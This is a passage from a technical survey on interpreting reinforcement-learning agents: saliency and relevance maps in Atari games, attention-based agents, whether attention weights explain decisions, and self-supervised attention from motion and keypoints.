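Across six training runs, relevance rose first on the ball, before the agents could play even moderately well, and a little later on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 of the 200 stages, it began to rise on the tunnels at the sides of the wall, and the agents started building tunnels at around the same time. A network without a hidden layer between its convolutional layers and its output also learned to follow the ball and paddle, but relevance never shifted to the tunnels. This network missed about one ball in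 four and did not learn to tunnel.

These results fit the tunnel experiment better than they might seem to. Lapuschkin and colleagues counted as tunnels only the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns, so their measurements don't imply that a tunnel in the middle of the wall would have had the same effect. The measurements also depend on the saliency method. When the team repeated them with gradient maps of the same networks, the tunnels did not stand out at any stage. The two methods measure different things, so they can disagree without either being faulty, but someone with only the gradient maps would have missed the change in strategy.

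Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, applied the idea to three versions of Pong and added a test of behaviour. They found that saliency developed in the same phases in all three versions. With two more co-authors, they extended this work into *Attention Trajectories*, whose final version appeared in 2026 and responds directly to the 7% figure. It mainly recommends measuring saliency on the same objects across algorithms, rewards and stages of training, then checking the differences against behaviour.

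Their measure is the "hierarchical attention profile" described earlier. As a formula, the total for an object $o_j$ is

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R^{(k)}_j(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $S$ is the set of most relevant units in the last hidden layer, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $R^{(k)}_j$ is the share of that unit's relevance that falls on the object's pixels. Suppose two units have relevance 0.6 and 0.3. The first gets half of its relevance from the ball and a tenth from the bricks, while the second gets a fifth from the ball and seven tenths from the bricks. For this frame, the ball's total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the bricks' total is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.27.

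Computing relevance separately for each unit changes the result less than the formula suggests. For a given frame, relevance propagation is linear, so if $S$ included every unit, the result would be the same as summing one ordinary relevance map by object. Leaving out the least relevant units saves time and reduces noise. The more important difference from earlier practice is that the frames and objects are fixed in advance, so nobody can choose a striking frame after seeing the maps.

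### Bricks, balls and buttons

DQN and QR-DQN agents, which had most of their saliency on Breakout's bricks, failed when the bricks changed colour, but A2C and PPO agents did not fail. The explanation fits the form Atrey and colleagues recommend: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned a response that depends on how they look, and its play will collapse if they look different. That prediction could easily have failed. Changes to the score display and wall altered a similar number of pixels without harming play, so DQN agents are unlikely to be fragile to all visual changes.

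Beylier and colleagues suspected that large replay buffers kept rare arrangements of bricks in the training data and so pushed the network to rely on them. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in such a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. When they trained agents with buffers of between 100 and a million steps, the bricks' share rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, varying the buffer size gives better evidence than comparing DQN with PPO, which differ in much more than their use of memory. Lapuschkin and colleagues had similarly found more relevance on the tunnels when the replay memory was larger.

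The profiles differed between algorithms in all four Atari games tested. On a standard test of group differences, where 0 means the groups are indistinguishable and 1 means they are completely separate, values ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents per algorithm. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and blur-based maps all confirmed that DQN and QR-DQN depended heavily on the bricks. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share of the saliency in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, possibly because its blurry maps spread saliency from the ball and score onto the wall. A researcher using only SmoothGrad might have wrongly expected those agents to be vulnerable too.

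In the two-ball Pong experiment, Beylier and colleagues kept the picture nearly the same and changed the rewards. Ball 1 always worked as in normal Pong, with a point for getting it past the opponent and a penalty for missing it. In one version, ball 2 was worth nothing. In another, the agent gained a point for each hit on ball 2 and lost one for each miss. Agents from the first version had more saliency on ball 1, and those from the second had more on ball 2. The two groups of 50 were almost completely separate (0.97 on the same scale).

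In trials where agents could reach only one ball, they usually went for the one with higher saliency. The rewards alone would have predicted this preference, so the agents' remaining interest in the worthless ball is more informative. The colour swap is a limited control because Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with the colours exchanged. It shows that neither colour is inherently more attractive, but not how an already trained agent would act if the colours changed.

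In their last experiment, Beylier and colleagues used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, controlled by a PPO agent. A screen shows a colour, and the agent has four seconds to press the matching one of four buttons. It receives camera images and proprioception, the sense of its own joints and forces. Proprioception had more weight than vision in the profiles. They suspected that the agent had learned where the buttons were and needed to look only at the screen.

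They tested this by training agents with buttons that moved by 10 cm at random. After 50 million steps, these agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed ones (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). The paper calls this a paired t-test, but the reported effect size and p-value match an unpaired test, which better suits two separate groups.

Three things weaken the result. Agents with moving buttons were far worse at the task, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so their higher saliency could reflect unfinished learning. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. They also changed the training instead of testing the agents whose behaviour they wanted to explain. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones. If the agent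 relies on its memory of where they were, it should reach for the old positions.

### Which objections remain

The profiles answer the complaint that nobody tests explanations, since each case study includes some check on behaviour or training. They also make reading maps less subjective, because another group can reproduce a measurement such as "about 60% of the saliency is on the bricks" but not an impression that the agent is celebrating. Tracking the same objects through training also helps, because an explanation then has to fit a sequence of changes rather than one picture.

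But someone still has to decide what counts as an object, which Beylier and colleagues name as a limitation. In their two-ball Pong, relevance propagation put most of its total on the listed objects, while the other three methods put more than 60% on the background. The profile normally leaves out the background, so it would not reveal a shortcut there. A profile for the Sonic agents that listed enemies, items and Sonic himself would have missed the clouds that Song and colleagues found by looking at the maps. Researchers therefore still need to look at whole maps to discover what to list.

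A list of objects also doesn't record the relations between them. The claim about Amidar's enemies concerned distance, but an object's total doesn't distinguish a near enemy from a far one unless the researcher first sorts the frames by distance. The same is true of speed and of the gap between ball and paddle.

The totals can also change for reasons unrelated to what an agent has learned. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share was higher before training began. During training, the larger ball led agents to learn faster and rely less on the paddles. The same number reflects both effects, and Beylier and colleagues say they could not fully separate them.

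The Amidar score raises the hardest objection to answer, because similar saliency went with very different results. A high total for the bricks correctly predicted that changing their colour would harm the agent's play, but it can't be used to tell whether a DQN agent uses the bricks to find a tunnel, to judge how far the game has progressed, or to recognise a position it has met before. Moving bricks could distinguish these possibilities, whereas recolouring them can't, because it changes only how the game draws its state. To find out whether an agent aims at tunnels, a researcher could open the same gap at different points along the wall, let the agent play on, and count how often the ball reaches the gap. An agent that aims should send the ball there more often than to the same spot in an unbroken wall.

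## Can an agent learn where to look from reward alone, and does that explain it?

An attention map is part of the network's own calculation, so if regions with no weight contribute nothing to the decision, no further test should be needed to see what the agent uses. Several designs learn such maps from reward alone, and some play Atari games as well as ordinary networks. But how much their maps explain depends on design details that aren't visible in the maps.

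### An agent that queries the screen

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an agent in which all information from the screen has to pass through attention. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer turn each colour frame into a grid of 27 × 20 positions, with 128 numbers at each. The agent splits each position's 128 numbers into a key of 8 for matching and a value of 120 that holds the content to pass on. It then appends the same 64-number code for the position to both.

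A second recurrent network, an LSTM, holds the agent's memory and chooses its actions. At each step, it produces four queries of 72 numbers from its state at the previous step. The agent compares each query $q^n$ with the key $K_{ij}$ at every position, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values $V_{ij}$:

$$A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q^n \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q^n \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a^n = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ij}$$

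$A^n$ is the attention map and $a^n$ is the answer that goes back to the LSTM. Each query, with its map and answer, forms an attention head. Suppose there are only three positions, and a query's scores against their keys are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the answer is almost a copy of the value at the first position.

This is a severe bottleneck, because the grid holds 64,800 content numbers (540 positions with 120 each) and the four answers contain only 736 numbers in total. The sum also discards the layout of the screen, so the agent needs the position code. A query can match content, so that the answer gives the position ("where is the enemy?"), or match a position, so that the answer gives the content ("what is in front of the car?"). Many queries mix the two.

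Mott and colleagues call their attention top-down because its queries come from the agent's memory rather than the current image. Researchers in this field usually use the term more broadly, for any attention trained only by reward.

### Scores on Atari

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and compared it with two agents that had a deeper convolutional network and no attention. One was feed-forward and the other had an LSTM. Scores are scaled so that human play is 100%.

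| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% |
| Feed-forward | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| LSTM without attention | 45.0% | 1222.0% |

The scores for individual games are less one-sided. The attention agent beat the feed-forward one in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. It did far better in Amidar (1,139% against 51%) and Seaquest (547% against 9%), but it barely learned Tennis (0.7% against 307%) or Kangaroo (0.6% against 179%). The LSTM agent would be the fairest comparison because it also has a memory, but it scored below 10% in many games that the other agents played well, so its training may have failed. The results support the claim that an agent can play competitively through this bottleneck, but they don't show that attention generally improves play.

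To test whether the queries need to come from memory, Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games. One used the same learned queries at every step, and the other weighted each position by the size of its key. The median score fell from 541% for the full agent to about 275% for both variants. Mott and colleagues report large drops in six games, but their table shows a tie in Enduro, so there were five. In Seaquest, the fixed queries scored much higher than the full agent (1,436% against 28%). However, the full agent scored 547% in Seaquest in the main comparison. The lower score may reflect a shorter training run or luck, but either way a difference between single scores in one game means little.

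### What the maps showed

The agent gave high weight to the player's figure, enemies and the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention ran along the paths ahead of the player. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it settled on a spot away from the player, and the agent moved when a ball or bullet crossed that spot. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip wires". Attention maps can highlight such a spot even when it is empty, but blur-based saliency can't, because blurring an empty patch of screen changes nothing. These are all still interpretations of the maps, and the trip-wire one needs a test, such as making a bullet stop just short of the spot.

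They ran three tests. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the left side of the image at the start of a game, where fish never appeared in training. The agent gave it high weight, moved towards it and fired. The fish survived because it was not part of the game, and the agent turned back and fired again. The agent reacted to the new object, but an agent without attention might have done the same.

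They also compared the attention maps with blur-based saliency in Ms. Pac-Man. Saliency for the policy matched one attention head, which covered the area near the player, and saliency for the value matched another, which covered paths further ahead. This agreement is encouraging, but the published comparison is only an example.

In the most useful test, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and let the agent play. The scores, as a percentage of normal, were 88 ± 11 in Breakout, 89 ± 13 in Ms. Pac-Man, 116 ± 29 in Seaquest and 98 ± 12 in Space Invaders. So these agents did not depend much on the low-weight parts of the map, though the Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man results are consistent with a loss of a fifth or more.

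### Adding attention to a standard network

Simpler designs insert attention into the standard DQN. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds a small module, FLS, after the last convolutional layer. The module computes one number for each grid position and multiplies the feature vector there by that number. The numbers come from the SoftPlus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is always positive but has no upper limit, so they form an attention map but not strictly a mask.

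The agents trained with PPO for 50 million steps, with five runs per design and game. The "sparse" version keeps the DQN layers. The "dense" version has filters that each cover a smaller area, which makes the maps sharper. However, it fits in memory only if the network sums the features over all positions. The table gives average scores, including those of a sparse version that also sums the features.

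| Game | No attention | Sparse | Sparse with summing | Dense with summing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

The sparse module did not hurt performance overall, hence the "free lunch" of the title. It may even have helped, but the scores vary too much to be sure (the standard deviation in Space Invaders was 13,230). Summing lowered the score in every game, probably because it discards positions. Mott and colleagues' position code addresses this problem, but Nikulin and colleagues did not try it. This left a choice between an agent that played well but had coarse maps and one that had sharp maps but usually played worse.

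*Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2019) used self-attention, in which the queries also come from the image and every position can draw on every other. The researchers trained six variants and a plain PPO agent on ten games, with three runs each. The main variant beat PPO in five games, including Demon Attack (315,727 against 222,650) and Ms. Pac-Man (4,217 against 3,342), but the gains in Freeway and Krull were about 1% or less. PPO did better in the other five, including Frostbite (2,503 against 1,481).

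They also report that attention "in one form or another" improved results in 60% of the games. A game counts as improved if any of the six variants beat PPO. If all seven networks were equally good, at least one variant would beat PPO in about 86% of games by chance, so the 60% figure is not evidence that attention helps.

In the main variant, the network adds the output of self-attention to the original features, so a position with no attention weight can still affect the action through those features. Manchin and colleagues made their maps with a method based on Grad-CAM rather than from the attention weights, so they are saliency maps, even though the agent uses attention.

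### Choosing ten patches

Soft attention gives every position at least a little weight. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) replaces it with hard selection, which discards everything outside a few chosen patches. The agent cuts a 96 × 96 colour image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. It computes a key and a query of four numbers each for every patch, and uses them to fill in a 529 × 529 table of attention weights. Each row adds up to one and shows how one patch's attention is divided among all the patches. The agent adds up each column and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.

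The controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the coordinates of those ten patches (20 numbers), not their contents. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters, while the PPO baseline has 445,955. Ranking and discarding patches has no useful gradient, so the researchers trained the agent with an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of the parameters and moves towards those that earn the most reward.

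In CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, the agent averaged 914 points, just over the 900 needed to solve it. Tang and colleagues then changed the scene without retraining and compared the agent with PPO and a "world model" agent, which acts on a compressed code learned by reconstructing images.

| CarRacing scene | Ten patches | PPO | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 914 | 865 | 901 |
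| Road and grass colours shifted | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob on the grass | 898 | 855 | 446 |

The agent also coped with changes in DoomTakeCover, a 3D game about dodging fireballs. Its score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls and to 1,035 with text on the screen. The world model's score fell from 959 to about 240 in both cases. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suit their method, because none alters the objects the agent needs.

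The agent failed when the scene changed more drastically. When a false lane appeared beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. It could not drive with videos playing in the background, and its score fell to −58 when the background was random noise. Training in the noisy scene from the start helped, but the agent still chose only patches of noise, never the road. It scored 452 when it chose five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty.

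The agent in the noisy scene scored hundreds of points, although its map seems to show an agent too distracted by noise to see the road. Tang and colleagues call its policy "noise-avoiding". The road contains no noise, so the positions of the noisy patches presumably indicated to the controller where the road was not, and more patches would have outlined it better.

Later papers modified the design. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) added an attention layer before the patch selection, and the agent then coped with unseen backgrounds, though the car jittered from side to side. In *Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022), agents that kept fewer patches scored higher in training but did worse in new environments. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaced square patches with regions of similar colour. Its agent scored higher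 in CarRacing than the patch-based agent, while comparing 2% as many items and using 62% fewer parameters.

### How much of the screen one cell covers

A bright cell on an attention map covers more of the screen than most pictures suggest. The receptive field of a cell is the area of the image that can affect it. If a layer has filters of width $k$ and stride $s$, the width of the receptive field $r$ and the spacing between neighbouring fields $d$ grow as follows, starting from $r_0 = d_0 = 1$:

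$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = s_l\, d_{l-1}$$

| DQN layer | Filter | Stride | Receptive field | Spacing | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 × 8 | 4 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 |
| Second | 4 × 4 | 2 | 20 × 20 | 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Third | 3 × 3 | 1 | 36 × 36 | 8 | 7 × 7 |

Each cell in the final grid therefore depends on 36 × 36 of the 84 × 84 pixels, or 18% of the frame. When the 7 × 7 map is stretched to the size of the frame, each cell covers a 12 × 12 square, only a ninth of the area it depends on. This can be misleading, because a square over the ball may be bright due to a brick 15 pixels away. Nikulin and colleagues avoid this problem by painting each cell's whole receptive field, which is why their sparse maps look so coarse.

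Because these fields overlap, a mask can hide a pixel near the middle of the frame only if it is zero in all 16 to 25 cells that cover the pixel.

In Mott and colleagues' design, the convolutional and recurrent layers also give each position a 36 × 36 view of the current frame. But the recurrent layer keeps a memory at each position and mixes it with the memories of neighbouring positions at every step, so information can spread by one position per step and cross the whole grid in 26 steps, which is under two seconds of play. A weight on one position shows where the agent read the information, but that information may have come from elsewhere on the screen.

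### What a low weight guarantees

A weight of exactly zero removes a feature vector from the calculation, unless the vector also enters by another route. Hard selection produces exact zeros, while softmax and SoftPlus give every vector a positive weight. *Visual Attention Methods in Deep Learning* (Hassanin, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) lists the weight that soft attention gives to unattended objects as one of its drawbacks.

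A small weight may not even reduce a feature's influence, because the next layer can make up for it. If a feature $f$ has a mask value $m$ and the next layer multiplies the result by $w$, the contribution is

$$w\,(m f) = (w m)\, f$$

With $f = 4$, $w = 0.5$ and no mask, the contribution is 2. A mask value of 0.1 cuts it to 0.2, but training can raise $w$ to 5 and bring the contribution back to 2. The map would then be dark at that position although the feature matters as much as before. In Mott and colleagues' design, large values can compensate for small weights in the same way. Their cutoff test suggests this didn't happen much in the four games they tried, but any other agent would need its own test.

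Nikulin and colleagues tested something similar. With all its parameters at zero, their module multiplies every feature by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. They expected the agent to play better with a default of 1, but the change made no significant difference. Later layers can easily compensate for a constant factor like this.

Fixed weights can't cancel a mask that changes from frame to frame. If a mask value is 0.1 in one frame and 1 in the next, raising the weight $w$ from 0.5 to 5 restores the first contribution but makes the second ten times too large. However, a changing mask creates a different problem, because the changes can themselves carry information.

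### When the mask contains the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this problem with handwritten digits, using an existing method that trains two networks together. The selector sees the whole image and chooses which pixels to reveal, and the predictor has to name the digit from those pixels alone. When the selector could reveal only one pixel, the predictor still named 96% of the digits correctly. A single pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit, but the selector had recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

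They proved that if the image fully determines the answer and there are at least as many pixels as possible answers, the best strategy under a penalty for revealing pixels is to reveal at most one. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions and a DQN grid has 49 cells, so the position of one bright cell could encode the action. Most agents aren't penalized for a large mask, so reward alone doesn't encourage such a code, but it doesn't prevent one either.

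They also showed that this kind of training can leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Suppose a Seaquest agent should surface when its oxygen is low and hunt fish when it is high. A mask network that sees the oxygen bar could highlight the surface in one case and the fish in the other. The policy could then choose the right action without seeing the bar, so the bar would be dark on every map even though it controlled the agent's behaviour. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that information can leak this way more generally, when the output depends only on the range a feature falls in, such as whether it is positive or negative.

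Some agents are designed to use positions as information. Tang and colleagues' controller receives only the positions of the selected patches, and ten ranked patches out of 529 can carry about 90 bits. The selection also depends on the whole image because every patch contributes to the ranking. In DoomTakeCover, the agent often chose patches on the panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that it used them as fixed points for judging distance to the fireballs. But the map would look the same if these patches were selected only when no fireball outranked them, so that their presence in the list indicated that few fireballs were near.

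Jethani and colleagues propose a check that would also suit agents. They train a separate predictor on images with randomly chosen parts hidden, so that it can't learn a code, and then test it on the selector's choices. For an agent, the predictor would learn to predict actions from randomly masked features. If it did much worse with the agent's own masks than the agent's play would suggest, the agent would probably be using the shape of the mask.

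### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already argued about what attention explains. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that give each word an attention weight when classifying texts or answering questions. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the output.

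Jain and Wallace found that attention did not reliably agree with gradients, and that very different attention weights could give nearly the same output. In networks that read the text with an LSTM in both directions, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The difference makes sense because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words, much as the recurrent layer in Mott and colleagues' agent mixes positions. For one negative film review, the network's attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

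Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without training a network to produce them. They also argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false. They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. These networks could do so, but changing the attention as much as Jain and Wallace's results had implied was possible affected the predictions.

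Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simple network that looked at each word without context. When detecting diabetes from hospital records, the network scored 0.75 with the original weights (1 is perfect), 0.50 with the imitator's weights and 0.40 with equal weights. The original attention had therefore picked out useful words. They concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the only faithful one.

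In another test, which is easy to apply to agents, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain a result that doesn't need it. Nikulin and colleagues' agent without attention is in effect the same test, since it treats all positions equally. It scored about as well as the sparse version in several games. This is a drawback of the "free lunch", because if an agent plays equally well without attention, its score gives no reason to think that it relies on the map.

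The dispute continues. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect and isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the earlier warning for agents and adds that attention weights leave out most of a network's other computations.

### Newer tests on agents

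Later agents have more specialised attention. *Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) uses one part of the network to estimate the state's value and another to estimate the advantage of each action, so each part has its own attention maps. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes attention for whole objects. Its value network gave weight only to the object that yielded reward, while versions without the causal attention spread weight over many objects. These maps are easier to read than a 7 × 7 grid, but they can leak information just as easily.

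The same questions now arise for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. To explain why its robot policy generalises, *WorldGuide* (2026) presents attention maps that cover the points of contact between gripper and object. *VLA-Trace* (2026) measures the overlap between attention and objects. In a task to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot at the right time. We would expect the same shift from a robot that was following the instruction and from one that had learned to do these things whenever it saw a stove and a pot.

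Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, separated these possibilities by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction. They named a different object, inserted an arbitrary noun or used an unrelated sentence. The new words changed the network's intermediate predictions of what to do, but often did not control the final action. Attention from a new target word could stay on the original object. An attention map from the normal task would have shown the right word linked to the right object, even though the word did not direct attention there.

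## Can attention be learned with neither annotations nor reward, and does it speed up learning?

An attention map that learns from reward alone gets little training signal until the agent starts to score. Unlabelled frames are far more plentiful, since an agent pressing buttons at random produces thousands of them. Self-supervised attention learns from which parts of the screen change across these frames, so it needs neither hand-labelled objects nor reward. The underlying assumption is that the parts of a scene that change are usually the parts an agent needs. Wu and colleagues built their masks on this assumption, following earlier work that used motion and keypoints.

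### Attention from motion

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. In *An Initial Attempt of Combining Visual Selective Attention with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and Ballard (2018) used it as an attention map for an A2C agent. They scaled the map to values between 1 and 2 and multiplied the last convolutional features by it. This amplified features in moving areas, at most doubling them, and reduced none. Batch normalisation then returned the features to a standard range.

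Liu and colleagues first tried the idea in Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball one pixel wide. On a plain background, DQN learned the game with or without attention. They then covered half the columns with dots almost as bright as the ball (0.9 against 1). Only the agent with both attention and batch normalisation still caught the ball more than 90% of the time. Agents with just one of the two, or neither, caught it about half the time. So attention can determine whether an agent learns a cluttered task, but the attention map in this test came from the true positions of the ball and paddle, which no real method would have.

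They report that an agent using flow maps moderately outperformed ordinary A2C on four Atari games, averaged over five runs. The agent also had batch normalisation, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from attention.

Goel, Weng and Poupart (2018), in *Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to account for the motion object by object. From two consecutive frames, it produces 20 masks $M^{(k)}$, a shift $t_k$ for each mask and a shift $c$ for the camera. The flow at pixel $(i,j)$ is

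$$F_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{20} M^{(k)}_{ij}\, t_k + c$$

If the camera is still and a mask shifts two pixels to the right, a pixel that belongs only to that mask, with a value of 0.9, has a flow of 1.8 pixels to the right. The network uses the flow to warp one frame into the other. Training reduces the difference between the warped frame and the real one, so it needs no labels.

The agent receives the 512 numbers from which the flow network produces these masks, along with the output of a second, ordinary network that can learn about static objects. It never multiplies its features by the masks themselves. Goel and colleagues trained the flow network on 100,000 frames of random play, then kept training it while the agent learned from reward. On 59 Atari games, A2C did notably better with the flow network added in 26 and worse in three. PPO did better in 25 and worse in nine.

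In Beam Rider, the flow network learned to mark beams of light that move but have no effect on the game, and it missed the much smaller enemies. The full agent still did no worse than ordinary A2C there, perhaps because its second network could find the enemies. Flow can also miss parts of a moving object. In Breakout, the network marked only the two ends of the paddle, because a small shift of a plain bar changes only the pixels at its ends.

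### Keypoints that rebuild a frame

Transporter, from Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, finds objects without computing flow. It picks two frames from the same stretch of play, between 1 and 20 frames apart, and tries to rebuild the later one (the target) from the earlier one (the source). One network turns each frame $x$ into a grid of features $\Phi(x)$. Another chooses a fixed number of keypoints and draws a soft blob around each, which gives a map $\mathcal{H}(x)$. Transporter then combines the two frames:

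$$\hat\Phi = (1-\mathcal{H}(x_s))\,(1-\mathcal{H}(x_t))\,\Phi(x_s) + \mathcal{H}(x_t)\,\Phi(x_t)$$

This erases the source's features around the keypoints of both frames and pastes in the target's features around the target's keypoints. A final network turns the result into a picture and fills any holes. If a ghost has moved between the two frames, the picture will match the target only if the keypoints have followed the ghost.

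Kulkarni and colleagues then gave an agent only the keypoints' coordinates and the features under them. After 100,000 steps of play, it beat SimPLe, a method that learns a model of the game, in four of five Atari games. It scored 19.3 to SimPLe's 12.7 in Breakout but lost by 237 to 371 in Seaquest. The 100,000 steps don't include the random play from which Transporter learned its keypoints. Goel and colleagues did account for such play, by shifting their learning curves by 100,000 frames.

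The method also requires choosing the number of keypoints before training. Kulkarni and colleagues set it to the largest number of moving things in each game. They name moving backgrounds as a limitation.

### From keypoints to a mask

Wu and colleagues kept Transporter's way of combining frames and replaced the keypoints with a mask. Their mask generator looks at one frame and gives each grid position a value $\Psi(x)$ between 0 and 1. The mask can mark any number of regions of any shape. The combined features are

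$$\hat\Phi(x_s,x_t) = (1-\Psi(x_s))\,(1-\Psi(x_t))\,\Phi(x_s) + \Psi(x_t)\,\Phi(x_t)$$

The left term is the background of the source frame, and the right term is the foreground of the target frame. A decoder turns the combination into an image $\hat x_t$, which should match the real target frame $x_t$.

A mask equal to 1 everywhere would make this trivial, because the decoder would simply receive all of the target's features. The loss therefore includes a charge for every position marked:

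$$L_{\text{attention}} = \lVert \hat x_t - x_t\rVert^2_{*} + \lVert \hat x_t^{\text{auto}} - x_t\rVert^2 + \lambda_m \lVert \Psi(x_t)\rVert_1$$

The star means that the sum includes only pixels whose squared error exceeds a threshold $\delta$, so small changes in the background don't count. The middle term is an ordinary autoencoder loss, which trains the decoder to rebuild the target from the target's own features and keeps those features informative. The last term is $\lambda_m$ times the sum of the mask's values, so a larger $\lambda_m$ gives a smaller mask.

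The agent runs the same mask generator on the current frame and, as described earlier, multiplies its own features by the result. The mask can learn alongside the agent, with the two losses added together:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + L_{\text{attention}}$$

It can also learn beforehand from recorded frames and then stay fixed.

### A ball in four cells

A very small example shows what this loss favours. Suppose that a screen has four cells, that each cell's feature is its brightness, and that the decoder copies features without changing them. A ball of brightness 1 moves from cell 1 to cell 3 on a black background, so $x_s = (1,0,0,0)$ and $x_t = (0,0,1,0)$. Let mask values be either 0 or 1, with $\lambda_m = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.005$. (These settings are for illustration. The autoencoder term is zero throughout because the decoder copies perfectly.)

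| Marked in source | Marked in target | Rebuilt target | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing | Cell 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Cell 1 | Cell 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cells 1 and 3 | Cells 1 and 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everything | Everything | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With no marks, the rebuilt picture shows the ball in its old place, so two cells are wrong. Marking the ball only in the target produces two balls. Marking only the ball in each frame gives the lowest loss. Without the penalty, the last three rows would all have a loss of zero, and training would not favor the small mask.

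More generally, let $d$ be the squared difference between an object and the background. If the object moves and stays unmarked, the error is $d$ in the cell it left and $d$ in the cell it entered. Marking it removes both errors but adds $\lambda_m$ to the loss, so it lowers the loss overall when $2d > \lambda_m$, as long as $d$ is above the threshold $\delta$.

This is still too simple, because the mask generator sees one frame at a time. It can't know which other frame will complete the pair, so it can't mark whatever has changed between the two. It has to learn which things tend to differ from frame to frame. Suppose that an object occupies a certain cell in a fraction $q$ of all frames, and that the two frames of a pair are independent random draws. The frames differ in that cell with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the average error without marking is $2q(1-q)d$. Marking the object whenever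 it is there costs $q\lambda_m$ on average. Dividing both by $q$ gives the condition for marking to lower the loss:

$$2(1-q)\,d > \lambda_m$$

### What varies and what matters

Because this condition doesn't include the reward, an obvious objection is that the method keeps whatever varies, whether or not it matters to the agent. The condition shows where this would cause trouble.

An object that is always in the same place has $q = 1$, so the left side is zero and marking the object never lowers the loss, however much the agent needs to know about it. The walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze, for example, stay in place within a level. An agent can learn to get around fixed walls without seeing them, but it would struggle if the walls changed.

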